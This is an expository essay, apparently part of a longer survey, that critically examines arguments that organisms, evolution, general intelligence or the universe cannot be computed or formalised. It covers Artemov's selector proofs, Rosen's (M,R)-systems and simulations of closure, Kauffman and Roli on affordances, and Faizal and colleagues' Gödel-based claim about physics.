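Logicians already knew that if PA is consistent, it proves every sentence in the series by direct calculation. Artemov adds what he calls a *selector proof*, which consists of a program s that constructs a PA proof of the nth sentence for any number n, and a single PA proof that s always succeeds. Mathematicians often reason this way. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they explain how to calculate the product's coefficients for any pair, and how to prove in each case that the answer is right.

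Artemov's program uses partial definitions of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for every level of complexity there is a formula that defines it for the sentences up to that level. Given a proof in PA, the program finds a level high enough for every line. It constructs an argument that the axioms in the proof are true at that level, that each rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true. The proof therefore cannot end in 0 = 1. PA can prove that the program works for every proof.

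PA can thus prove "for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". To derive Con(PA) from this, PA would need the general principle that whatever it proves is true, which it lacks. Artemov shows that selector proofs give PA no new theorems. Gödel's theorem still rules out a selector proof in which all the individual proofs use the same finite set of PA's axioms, because PA could then derive Con(PA). Artemov's selector needs more and more of the induction axioms as the proofs it examines become more complex.

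The method also applies to PA_ω, the combination of PA₀, PA₁, PA₂ and so on from the debate over Lucas's argument. Any proof in PA_ω is a proof in some PAₙ, and Con(PAₙ) is an axiom of PA_ω, so the proof cannot end in 0 = 1. This reasoning can be carried out in PA_ω for each proof individually, though PA_ω cannot prove Con(PA_ω).

Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed that PA has no selector proof that PA with Con(PA) added is consistent. A more basic difficulty with selector proofs is that the formal condition is too easy to meet. Artemov himself describes a trick selector that first checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does, the selector can still prove that n doesn't, since anything follows from a contradiction. If n doesn't, the selector proves this by calculation. PA can verify that this selector always succeeds, but that is no evidence of consistency, because the same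 trick works in an inconsistent system. Artemov excludes it by requiring an informal proof of consistency that makes sense in its own right, which PA then formalises. He notes that logicians already need informal judgement to prefer Con(PA) to Rosser's version of the consistency statement, which PA proves.

Even the selector based on truth does little to reassure someone who doubts PA, because it uses the axioms in a given proof to show that those same axioms are true. The construction also works for PA with the denial of Con(PA) added. That system has a selector proof of its own consistency and also proves, as a single sentence, that it is inconsistent.

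Artemov argues that Con(PA) demands more than consistency. PA cannot exclude structures that satisfy all its axioms but contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", one of which might pass for the code of a proof of 0 = 1 without encoding a real proof. This explains why PA cannot prove Con(PA), but it does not make the sentence a bad expression of consistency. Interpreted as a statement about ordinary whole numbers, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent. PA's inability to exclude the extra numbers affects every statement that begins "for every number", and mathematicians do not usually conclude that such statements mean more than they seem to.

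Artemov claims that his results "dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument". They do count against the idea that a machine cannot reason at all about its own consistency, since PA can prove, for any given proof, that it does not end in a contradiction. But Lucas needed only one sentence that a person can prove and the machine cannot. PA still cannot prove Con(PA) or its Gödel sentence, so anyone who can prove Con(PA) can prove something that PA cannot. The difficulty for Lucas is still the one Putnam identified in 1960, which is to show that a person could establish the consistency of a machine that matched all of human mathematics.

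## Attempts to compute what Rosen said could not be computed, since 2002

Rosen's critics have looked for mistakes in his proof that no machine is closed to efficient causation, and have written programs that contain the closed loop he thought impossible. His defenders reply that the critics misread the proof and that the programs only imitate closure.

### Where the proof breaks

In 2002 Christopher Landauer and Kirstie Bellman used examples to argue that the (M,R)-system, Rosen's model of an organism as three functions that produce one another, is mathematically unsound. Chu and Ho found the examples illuminating, but thought a defender could answer that Landauer and Bellman had chosen the wrong ones. Rosen needed the construction to work for organisms, not for every set of functions.

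Chu and Ho therefore tried to prove a general result. They reject two premises of Rosen's proof. One is that analysing a mechanism always amounts to taking it apart. For Rosen, analysing a system means describing it by several measurements that together identify its state. On Chu and Ho's definition, two measurements take a system apart only if its states fall into two groups, with one measurement constant throughout the first group and the other constant throughout the second.

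In a system with the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11, analysis works by measuring the first and second digits, which together identify the state. Taking the system apart would mean dividing its states into two groups. If the second digit is always 0 in one group, the other group contains both 01 and 11, whose first digits differ, so the division fails. Every other attempt fails in the same way. Chu and Ho prove that analysis and taking apart differ for every finite system with more than three states.

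A defender of Rosen could dispute the definition, because it implies that looking at each of two coins in turn does not take the pair apart, even though anyone can separate them. The pair also has four states. But Rosen wrote that in a mechanism "any mode of analysis whatsoever" is equivalent to taking apart, and this premise is doubtful even for the coins. We could identify the pair's state equally well by recording how the first coin lies and whether the two match, but whether they match is not a property of either coin.

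The other premise is that a mechanism's largest model contains everything knowable about it. Chu and Ho imagine a grid of cells, like the Game of Life, whose starting pattern makes it work as a Turing machine. The largest model of the grid records the state of every cell. A second grid with the same rules but a random starting pattern has the same largest model, though it almost certainly does not work as a Turing machine. The largest model therefore leaves out how the system is organised, which Rosen's proof needs it to include. Chu and Ho conclude that his theorem may be true but he has not proved it.

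Wells offers a counterexample to the theorem itself. A machine in Turing's 1936 paper prints 010101… forever by cycling through four internal states. Wells considers this closed causal loop a conclusive rebuttal, but Rosen's theorem does not rule out machines that repeat their states. His closure requires components that produce one another. Each of the machine's states leads to the next but does not produce it, since all four are in its table of instructions from the start.

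Wells has a better argument against one of Rosen's inferences. Rosen held that software can never produce hardware, and he overlooked the possibility that a machine's hardware parts might act directly on each other. A program can direct a machine tool to cut a replacement part for the tool, so Rosen's claim about software is false as a general statement about machines.

Wells also found Rosen contradicting himself in two late essays. Both describe a series of controls, each added to deal with disturbances that the previous one let in. For example, a thermostat protects a room from changes in the weather, but damp air may corrode the thermostat, which then needs protection too. In one essay, Rosen says that if the series turns back on itself and stops, the result contains closed loops and is not a mechanism, but in the other he says that a system is a mechanism if every such series stops.

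### The defence from ambiguity

A. H. Louie, a mathematician and former student of Rosen's, has been his most persistent defender. In *Topology and Life Redux*, Louie and Kercel (2007) write that "no attempted debunking of Rosen has been successful". They restate Rosen's theorems, relying on the proof in *Life Itself*, and add an argument of their own.

In Rosen's loop, the letter b stands both for a product of metabolism and for the replication function, β. Louie and Kercel follow the loop round from b, through repair, replication and metabolism, and arrive back at b:

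f(b(Φ(b))) = b.

The b on the right could be the product or the function. They say that the two outcomes differ, that neither contradicts the other, and that no algorithm derives one from the other. An algorithm may not contain an ambiguous step, so they conclude that no algorithm can describe an (M,R)-system. In their view, identifying b with β requires knowing what the symbols mean.

But programs often use one object in two roles. The Python program that prints its own text does this with a string, and the code determines which role the string has at each point. If the mathematics does not pair b with β, a programmer can write the pairing into the program, as Rosen did in his model. When there are finitely many kinds of molecule, each of Rosen's functions is a finite table of inputs and outputs, which a computer can store.

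Louie and Kercel also argue that closed loops are impredicative and that impredicative structures cannot be computed. To show that such structures make sense, they cite Peter Aczel's proof that the equation X = {X} has exactly one solution in his set theory, which allows sets to contain themselves. Rosen's critics can accept this proof, because a dot with an arrow pointing back to itself represents that set completely, and a computer can store the drawing.

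In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009), Mossio, Longo and Stewart reply that Rosen's loop is circular without being impredicative, and that impredicative definitions can be computable anyway. Their example is System F, a formal system in which the definition of a type can refer to the collection of all types, including the one being defined. It describes a large class of computable functions, and computer scientists have used it to design programming languages. The psychologists Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey had argued in 2006 that closed systems are not computable because they contain impredicativities, but in 2008 they wrote that there is "no necessary connection" between the two.

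### Solving for a function that appears in its own definition

Mossio and colleagues also set out to show directly that closure is computable. They wrote Rosen's loop as an equation in the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s and that can express everything a Turing machine can compute. For example, λx.x + 1 is the function that adds 1 to its input, and (λx.x + 1)4 is that function applied to 4, which gives 5. The same expression can serve as a function, an input or an output, and a function can be applied to itself.

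A simpler equation of the same kind defines the sum of the whole numbers up to n. The total for 0 is 0, and the total for any larger n is n plus the total for n − 1. This definition mentions the function it is defining. To remove the circle, let F take any function g and return a new function:

F(g) gives 0 for the input 0, and n + g(n − 1) for any larger input n.

The function we want is one that F leaves unchanged, which mathematicians call a *fixed point* of F. The lambda calculus has an expression that finds one for any F:

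Y = λy.(λx.y(xx))(λx.y(xx)).

Write W for λx.F(xx). Then YF is WW. Applying W to W means putting W in place of x in F(xx), which gives F(WW). So

YF = F(YF),

and YF is a fixed point of F. We can use it to calculate the total for 2:

1. (YF)2 = F(YF)2 = 2 + (YF)1
2. (YF)1 = F(YF)1 = 1 + (YF)0
3. (YF)0 = F(YF)0 = 0

The answer is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. The circular definition works because each step unfolds it once, and the unfolding stops at 0.

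Mossio and colleagues write Rosen's loop as three equations, where A is the material the organism takes in and B stands for both the product and the replication function:

- fA = B
- ΦB = f
- Bf = Φ

Putting fA for B in the third equation gives Φ = (fA)f. The second then becomes

f = ((fA)f)(fA).

Now f appears in its own definition. If G = λx.((xA)x)(xA), the equation becomes f = Gf, so f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a program that writes a program that writes the first one.

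This solution satisfies the equations, but a computer can never finish working out what f does. It has to replace f by ((fA)f)(fA), which starts with f again, so it has to replace that too, and there is no case like 0 at which it can stop. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that the cycle does not halt and offer the solution only as proof that one exists. They also note that Rosen's definition of "simulable" requires a program to halt, so his proof might be correct for that narrower meaning.

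Requiring programs to halt does not save his conclusion, however, because it is easy to satisfy the three equations with functions that always halt. Here is an example in Python (not taken from Mossio and colleagues):

```python
def metabolism(x):
    return replication

def repair(x):
    return metabolism

def replication(x):
    return repair
```

`metabolism` returns `replication` when given any material, `repair` returns `metabolism` when given `replication`, and `replication` returns `repair` when given `metabolism`. All three equations hold, but each function's output doesn't depend on its input, and each returns a function that already existed instead of making one. The equations are therefore too weak to express what Rosen meant by closure, and a program that satisfies them need not resemble an organism.

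The biochemists María Luz Cárdenas, Juan Carlos Letelier, Athel Cornish-Bowden and their co-authors reviewed the dispute in 2010 to clarify the conditions for closure, because they thought people had misunderstood the logic by which Rosen achieved it. In *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) cite the 2010 review when they warn that solutions in the lambda calculus may not correspond to anything biological.

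Mossio and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They found Rosen's third equation biologically implausible because it makes the metabolism f the raw material for Φ. If f consists of enzymes and Φ of nucleic acids such as DNA, the enzymes help build the nucleic acids but are not their raw material. They proposed letting each program use any plausible ingredients, and left it to biologists who can program to write realistic versions.

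### A network that makes its own catalysts

A more realistic model uses ordinary chemistry. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010), in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, whose co-authors include Cárdenas and Cornish-Bowden, simulated a network that takes in three ingredients, S, T and U. It has three catalysed reactions:

- **Metabolism:** S + T → ST, with STU as the catalyst.
- **Replacement of STU:** ST + U → STU, with SU as the catalyst.
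- **Replacement of SU:** S + U → SU, with STU as the catalyst.

ST, SU and STU all break down over time, so the network has to keep making them. Each catalyst is a product of the network, which is therefore closed to efficient causation. This closure depends on STU catalysing two reactions. An STU molecule binds an S and then either a T, producing ST, or a U, producing SU, and it is unchanged at the end of either reaction. It does this without the endless division of a component's states that Rosen had argued a second function would require.

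To simulate the network, Piedrafita and colleagues broke the catalysed reactions into eight reversible steps and added three breakdown reactions. The speed of each step depends on the concentrations of the molecules involved. For the step in which STU picks up S to form STUS, the net rate is

10 × [S] × [STU] − 10 × [STUS],

where the brackets stand for concentrations. EMBL-EBI's *SBML Model Report* (2016) lists all the constants and fixes S, T and U at 4, 2 and 1. The units are arbitrary. The other eight concentrations vary, giving eight differential equations. Piedrafita and colleagues solved them numerically with the program Matlab and checked the results with COPASI, a program for simulating biochemical networks, or the other way round.

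The network cannot start from S, T and U alone, because every reaction needs a catalyst. It can start from a seed, provided there is enough of it. The table gives the smallest starting concentration that works for several seeds when ST, SU and STU all break down at the same rate:

| Seed | Breakdown rate 0.1 | Breakdown rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| STU | 0.135 | 11.460 |
| STUSU | 0.114 | 6.801 |
| SUSTU | 0.278 | 8.845 |
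| ST alone | never starts | never starts |
| SU alone | never starts | never starts |

Every concentration falls to zero unless there is enough seed, in which case the network settles into the same steady state whichever seed is used. The steady concentration of ST is 15.63 at the lower breakdown rate and 14.32 at the higher one. ST and SU each fail alone because neither reacts directly with S, T or U, but together they can start the network because they react with each other. EMBL-EBI's file sets the breakdown rate to 0.3 and starts with 5 units of STU, which is below the threshold, so the network should die out when the file is run unaltered.

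For these constants, no steady state with living chemistry exists once the breakdown rate exceeds about 0.37. A collapsed network does not revive when the rate falls again unless something reseeds it. But a working network can recover from large disturbances. Piedrafita and colleagues removed every form of STU from a network in its steady state, and the remaining molecules rebuilt the STU. They also raised ST to a hundred times its normal concentration, and the network returned to the same state.

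The differential equations treat concentrations as continuous and ignore chance. In simulations that follow individual molecules, the network always dies out eventually, because at some point every catalyst will break down. In volumes above about 10⁻¹⁹ litres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the volume of a typical bacterium, the network lasts so long on average that this hardly matters.

Piedrafita and colleagues said only that there was "no obvious reason" why such a network should not be simulated, and then simulated it. They did not claim to have settled the dispute about Rosen. A defender could reply that Rosen's theorem requires only one of a closed system's models to be non-simulable. That reply is hard to test for a real cell, but the eleven reactions define this network completely, and the program computes everything that happens in it to any accuracy we choose. A further model that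 could not be simulated would therefore add no information about the network's successive states.

### Putting time into the loop

Rosen's diagrams leave out time, so each of the three functions seems to need the others to exist before it does. In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, Korbak objects to leaving out time and to assuming that an organism's material doesn't matter. He shows that (M,R)-systems can be rewritten to include time, and that Rosen's argument then fails.

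A simple way to see why is to label each function with the time at which it exists:

- b at time t + 1 is what f at time t makes from the materials.
- f at time t + 1 is what Φ at time t makes from b.
- Φ at time t + 1 is what b at time t makes from f.

Each line depends only on things that already exist, so the dependence is no longer circular and a program can work forward from any starting point. This also describes cells better, since a ribosome helps to make parts for later ribosomes and never makes itself.

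The spiral is closed if closure requires only that the organism make replacements for all its catalysts. A defender of Rosen might object that a spiral is not a closed loop, but if closure requires a thing to be its own maker at a single moment, no cell is closed either.

### Communicating automata and (F,A)-systems

Computer scientists have translated Rosen's diagram into several programming notations. In 2013 Derek Gatherer and Vashti Galpin used Bio-PEPA, a process algebra (a language for describing processes that run side by side and interact). Their version reached stable states under some conditions, but they did not claim a formal proof that (M,R)-systems are computable. Gatherer and other colleagues later expressed the diagram in the Unified Modelling Language, a standard notation for designing software.

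In 2016 Palmer, with Gatherer and another colleague, used X-machines, which are automata with a memory. As López-Díaz and colleagues explain, the memory counts how many times a catalyst has acted, and after a fixed number of uses the automaton enters a "death" state. They argue that one automaton cannot represent the whole loop, but several that exchange messages can. For instance, when the automaton for a material interacts with the automaton for a catalyst, the result is a product and a catalyst whose count has gone up by one.

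López-Díaz and colleagues apply this approach to a newer model of the cell, the fabrication-assembly or (F,A)-system, which the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr published in 2021. Hofmeyr wanted to avoid two weaknesses of Rosen's (M,R)-system. The replication step works only if the evaluation map is invertible, and Rosen took inspiration from the idea that each gene makes one enzyme, which biologists now consider too simple.

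In an (F,A)-system, part of the cell's machinery follows instructions, as a ribosome follows an RNA copy of a gene. Newly made protein chains then have to fold and assemble into working parts, which they can do only in the right surroundings. Membrane transporters, which are also assembled in the cell, maintain those surroundings. Because the cell makes all the machinery that makes its parts, it is closed to efficient causation. The instructions can vary without breaking this closure, so the cell can evolve. None of the maps in the system has to be invertible.

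López-Díaz and colleagues conclude that living things are *hypercomputational*, meaning they can do what no Turing machine can. They think a single automaton cannot capture an organism's self-reference, but a group of communicating automata can. This conclusion does not follow, because one computer can run a group of automata by advancing each in turn and keeping a list of the messages between them. Where the model chooses between outcomes by chance, the computer can use random numbers. López-Díaz and colleagues cite the logician Martin Davis for the principle that non-computable inputs make non-computable outputs possible, but the tables that define their automata contain no non-computable inputs.

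The same paper gives a method for simulating an (F,A)-system, building on Korbak's treatment of time. The method turns the system into a network of probabilities in which each component depends on materials and earlier components. A program then draws a random value for each component in order, which an ordinary computer can do if it can calculate the probabilities. The paper also says that even the simplest self-catalysing reactions need hypercomputation, but Piedrafita and colleagues had simulated such reactions with standard software in 2010.

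### Imitating closure and having it

Louie and Kercel hold that computer imitations of closed systems are "uninformative of their key properties". Mossio and colleagues partly agree. They accept that no computation can be a model of closure in Rosen's strict sense, which requires the model to have the same pattern of efficient causes as the organism. In Rosen's terms, a Turing machine has one efficient cause, its reading head, and no computer makes its own reading head by computing. Mossio and colleagues claim only that a program can simulate closure, by setting up structures that construct and maintain one another inside the computer.

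We can test whether a physical object is itself closed. If we destroy every copy of one enzyme in a cell but leave its gene and the rest of the machinery intact, the cell may make more. If we destroy part of the processor running Piedrafita's network, the simulated molecules will not repair it. The computer therefore simulates a closed system without being closed itself. This supports the defenders if they mean that running a simulation does not make a computer alive, but it has no bearing on whether the simulation gets the cell's successive states right.

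Chemists could test that by building a network like Piedrafita's in a flask. They would first supply the catalysts from outside and check that a program predicts the concentrations. Then they would stop the supply and let the network make its own catalysts. If Rosen's theorem limits simulation, the program's predictions should start to fail at that point, and keep failing after the chemists have ruled out unknown reactions and measurement errors. If the predictions hold, making its own catalysts has not made that network any less open to simulation.

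A failure would be strong evidence but not proof. It is always possible to write a program that fits a finite set of measurements, so the evidence would have to come from repeated failures of programs built on the known chemistry. The experiment would also test the charge that simulations are uninformative, because Piedrafita's program makes a claim about what produces what: it predicts that neither ST nor SU can start the network alone but that the two together can.

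## Later claims that evolution or the universe cannot be formalised, since 2012

Rosen argued that no program can capture everything about a single organism. Since 2012 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his co-authors have made a similar claim about the evolution of life as a whole, and in 2025 four physicists made a similar claim about the universe. Kauffman's group mentions Gödel's theorem mainly as a comparison, while the physicists use it as a premise.

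### The uses of a screwdriver

Before physicists can predict the motion of billiard balls, they have to specify every combination of positions and momenta the balls could have. They call this set the *phase space*, and the laws of motion determine a path through it. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) argues that evolution has no fixed phase space.

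Their main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish hover without sinking or rising. By their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, and a sac that held both air and water could take on the new function of controlling buoyancy. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live in them. Nobody could have listed these possibilities beforehand. The argument runs as follows:

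1. A law of motion determines a path only within a phase space that physicists can specify in advance.
2. The phase space of evolution must include the functions of organisms' parts, because natural selection acts on what the parts do for the whole organism.
3. Nobody can list in advance every function that a part might acquire.
4. So nobody can specify the phase space of evolution in advance, and no law determines how life evolves.

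Longo and colleagues accept that physics may fully explain a heart that already exists. They point out that physicists can handle a varying number of particles only because they know what kinds might appear.

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make the same point with household objects. A screwdriver can drive screws, open a can of paint, wedge a door shut or form the tip of a fishing spear. In 1265 nobody could have used one to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what uses people will find for it in the next thousand years. We also cannot deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight does not tell us that its corners can crack coconuts. They call such uses *affordances*, a term the psychologist James Gibson introduced for what an environment offers an animal.

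The third premise is plausible, but the second is doubtful. The particles in a lung follow the same laws whether or not anyone has thought of buoyancy. Suppose a computer could calculate the movements of every particle in a lake full of lungfish. If fish with some water in their lungs hovered more easily and left more offspring, swim bladders could appear in the simulation even though none of its variables stood for buoyancy. The rules of the Game of Life likewise cover only live and dead cells, and people named its moving patterns after seeing them. Where mutations depend on quantum chance, the computer could use random numbers and produce a possible history of life, though probably not ours.

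In the published reviews of *The World Is Not a Theorem*, one reviewer asked whether the positions of an organism's molecules might in principle provide a phase space, which would make the obstacle only a limit on our knowledge. Kauffman and Roli answered that the obstacle is "ontological", meaning that it lies in the world itself. But in the article, they answer a similar objection, based on Laplace's imaginary intellect that knows every force and the position of every particle, by saying that "we are clearly referring to human impossibility".

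If they mean human impossibility, their conclusion is about what people can predict and does not rule out simulation. If they mean something stronger, they have to explain why the movements of the particles do not determine what the organisms do. They answer that hearts exist because animals with hearts survived, so we have to look at the whole animal to understand the part. In *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), they still held that physics alone cannot explain the biosphere without referring to functions. This may well be true of explanation, but a simulation of the particles would contain the surviving animals too, even if nobody running it referred to functions.

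Kauffman and Roli also stress that the universe is too young for every possible complex thing to have existed. There are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids. Even if each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, making them all would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. They give 10³⁷, but their own figures imply the larger number. This shows that history matters, since most complex things will never exist, but not that the possibilities are impossible to specify. A few lines of code define the whole list of proteins, although no computer could finish printing it.

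### Whether set theory can describe uses

Kauffman and Roli go on to claim that no mathematics based on set theory can model the emergence of new affordances. Since mathematicians can build numbers, equations and geometry from sets, this would exclude nearly everything. They give three main reasons:

- Two sets are identical if they have the same members, but we cannot prove whether a screwdriver and an engine block have the same uses.
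- Defining the number zero would require a set of objects with no uses, and they deny that there is one.
- The axiom of choice implies that the members of any set can be put in order, but uses have no order.

None of these reasons succeeds. The first axiom states what makes two sets identical, whether or not anyone can find out if they are. The programs that run forever form a set, even though no program can list exactly those programs. The empty set exists even if every object has a use. The order that the axiom of choice provides need not be meaningful, so any uses that have descriptions could be ordered alphabetically.

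Kauffman and Roli object that the names of future uses do not exist yet. But people can write new names in existing letters, so a program that prints every possible string of letters will eventually print every description of a use that anyone ever writes in that alphabet. Its output would be useless for prediction, because nothing in it separates the real uses from the nonsense. The difficulty is therefore in predicting the uses, and changing the foundations of mathematics would not remove it.

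*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) uses sets to describe affordances as relations between an actor, an object and an environment, and it includes a version for borderline cases. Kauffman and Roli could accept this, because they object only to models of how new affordances arise over time.

Kauffman and Roli mention Gödel only in their introduction, as the person who set the limits of deductive systems. They then describe a kind of incompleteness they consider overlooked, which is that a formal system's conclusions are already contained in its axioms. Gödel showed something different, that some truths are not among those conclusions. The sets that logicians have proved unlistable also have exact definitions, whereas Kauffman and Roli hold that the uses of a thing are indefinite. If they are right, no theorem about listing applies to those uses.

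In *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022), Kauffman also concludes that there can be no "final theory" of physics for a universe that contains an evolving biosphere. That follows if a final theory must predict new functions under the names biologists will one day give them, but physicists who hope for a final theory usually want only the laws that particles obey.

### Artificial agents and unforeseen uses

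Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, apply the argument to computers:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to discover new uses for things, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork and a waxed rag.
2. An algorithm can only make deductions within categories that its designers have supplied, explicitly or implicitly.
3. Nobody can deduce the new uses of a thing from its known ones.
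4. So no algorithm can discover new uses, and artificial general intelligence is impossible for anything equivalent to a Turing machine.

They imagine a robot whose task is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block that it has been using as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp, or even tip it onto a coconut. But they argue that the robot could not tell that the block's hardness will be useful and that moving it left will not. If the task needs several such steps, the robot could complete it only by luck.

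The second premise does not distinguish a program's instructions, which may be fixed, from what the program can learn by following them. The robot does not need the concept "hard and sharp" to repeat a movement that once opened a coconut. Natural selection also starts from variations that arise without regard to their usefulness. *AI-GAs* (2019) describes Darwinian evolution as "a remarkably simple algorithm" and proposes looking for programs that endlessly generate new challenges and solutions. It concedes that nobody knows everything that made natural evolution so productive. Roli and colleagues point out that evolution in simulated worlds such as Tierra and Avida has always stalled at some level of complexity. This is a real difficulty for the proposal, but past programs cannot show that every possible program will stall.

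Roli and colleagues also argue that even when a program learns, its categories are implicit in the algorithm, the training and the measure of success that its designers chose. They say that even behaviour that surprises us was deducible. These replies make their argument hard to test, because they could describe any use that a program found as implicit from the start. They would also need to show that an animal's discoveries are not implicit in its chemistry and surroundings in the same way.

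They explain the difference by saying that organisms build and maintain themselves, so things can be good or bad for them, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise holds that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's actions do not come from the "historicity" of its internal organisation. In a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a commenter objected that this seems to mean memory, and that language models have plenty of it in the weights they learn in training. The objection is fair if they mean only memory, but they have in mind a system that continually rebuilds itself, and a model's weights do not repair the computer. This difference may bear on whether a program can want anything, but it does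 not show that a program without wants could never discover a new use for an object, such as opening coconuts with an engine block.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, shift the argument from uses to relevance. Before solving a problem, an organism has to pick out the features of its surroundings that matter. An algorithm that did this by searching for the best set of features would first need to know where to search. Choosing where to search is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms must identify relevant features in some other way.

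The regress is a problem for a program that has to justify every choice before making it, but a program can instead start with a built-in way of directing its attention and revise it when it works badly, much as a newborn animal starts with reflexes. Jaeger and colleagues would say that this only mimics relevance, since the program has no stake in the result. In a July 2026 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger still said that the ability to judge which problems are worth solving separates organisms from AI.

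Roli and colleagues describe their argument as "an incompleteness argument of the kind Gödel made". Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that the world cannot be completely formalised if mathematics cannot be. Gödel gave a method that takes any suitable formal system and produces a specific sentence that the system cannot prove. Both papers offer only an analogy to this, because neither has a method that takes a program and produces a specific behaviour that the program cannot show. Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may model "some (maybe even most)" of what an organism does, and Jaeger and colleagues allow simulation as an approximation. They deny only that any one formal description is complete, which is a much weaker claim than their conclusion about artificial intelligence.

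Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that the human brain and nervous system are too complex for anyone to model or emulate perfectly. Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) adds that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict an open environment. That is correct, but a real brain cannot reliably predict an open environment either, and the simulation would still do whatever the person did.

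### Undecidable questions about evolving systems

Unlike Kauffman, Santiago Hernández-Orozco and his colleagues offer theorems about evolution. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016), they define evolution as a computable process in which a system adapts to its environment. They call it open-ended, in the strong sense, if the complexity of the adapted states keeps growing without repeatedly falling back. Their measures of complexity give low values to both simple and random states. They prove that this growth is limited if the system's adaptation is decidable, so strong open-ended evolution requires undecidability.

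A simplified argument shows where such a limit comes from. The state of a computable system at step t can be described by giving its rules, its starting state and t. Only t changes, and any number up to a million can be written in twenty binary digits. If a program could find the steps at which the system is adapted, an adapted state could be identified by its place in the count instead of its step number. The hundredth adapted state might not occur until step 10⁵⁰, but "the hundredth adapted state" would be enough to identify it. Descriptions of adapted states would then lengthen only as fast as the numbers counting them, however long the system took to reach them. If no program can find those steps, adapted states cannot be described in this way.

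This is a proper use of undecidability, but it does not limit simulation. The theorem covers computable systems, so a computer can calculate every state of each of them. The undecidable questions are about which states are adapted and when they will appear. This is a problem for the view that only organisms can evolve without limit, because the theorem treats undecidability as a condition that computable systems might meet. Roli and colleagues can answer that they use "open-ended" differently, to mean producing new functions that nobody could have specified. The theorem is not about functions in that sense, and biologists would have to determine whether real populations meet its definition.

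Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues make a more speculative proposal in *Biological arrow of time* (2024). They argue that organisms encode patterns from their own behaviour and surroundings in parts such as genes, and so contain partial models of themselves. They conjecture that this creates a tension between what an organism can encode at a given stage and what its environment makes possible. They compare this gap with Kauffman's "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what exists now. In their account, a major evolutionary transition resolves the tension but also expands what is possible and creates new tensions.

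The link to logic is again an analogy. A formal system that cannot settle a sentence can be replaced by a stronger one, which has unsettled sentences of its own, and evolution might proceed in a similar way. The paper also compares evolutionary novelty with a *Turing jump*, the step from ordinary computers to machines that can solve the halting problem for ordinary computers. But a short program can add a Gödel sentence to a system as an axiom, while no program can perform a Turing jump. Evidence that evolution repeatedly does something like adding axioms would therefore give no reason to think that it performs Turing jumps. The proposal is a hypothesis about how complexity grows and does not prove anything about what a computer can simulate.

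### The universe as a formal system

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that the universe cannot be a computer simulation. They start from the search for a theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise from something more basic. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An algorithmic theory of everything would be a consistent formal system F that contains arithmetic.
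2. By Gödel's theorem, some true sentences in the language of F have no proof in F.
3. Some of these sentences state physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. Every fact must have an adequate explanation, so the full theory of nature must include something non-algorithmic that goes beyond F.
5. Any simulation would be algorithmic, so it would leave this part out.
6. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

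The non-algorithmic part is a "truth predicate" T, which certifies true sentences that F cannot prove. Faizal and colleagues expect T to be "actualized in nature", as the curved geometry of general relativity is. They think the Lucas–Penrose argument showed that human understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof, but logicians have shown that its usual premises do not imply this.

The second step applies Gödel's theorem correctly if F is as they describe it, but the third step does not follow from the second. A Gödel sentence is about whole numbers, and a system that can neither prove nor disprove it may still settle every question about what happens next in a physical world. Peano arithmetic, for example, can express the rules of the Game of Life and prove which cells will be live after any given number of steps from any finite starting pattern.

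Faizal and colleagues support the third step with a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Chaitin proved that every suitable formal system has a limit, L, such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L. Faizal and colleagues instead state that the system cannot decide any *sentence* whose own complexity is greater than a certain number. This is false. If n is a randomly chosen number with a billion digits, the sentence "n = n" is about as complex as n, but it has a one-line proof. So even if a complete description of a black hole is extremely complex, it need not be undecidable.

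The conditions on T are also contradictory. One of them requires every sentence that T certifies to hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms of F. But Gödel proved in 1929, in his *completeness* theorem for ordinary logic, that any such sentence has a proof from the axioms. T would therefore certify only sentences that F already proves, whereas the paper's argument requires it to certify the Gödel sentences of F. The physicists could instead require only that the sentences be true, but T would then be a list of truths, and they would need a separate reason to think that any physical process depends on it.

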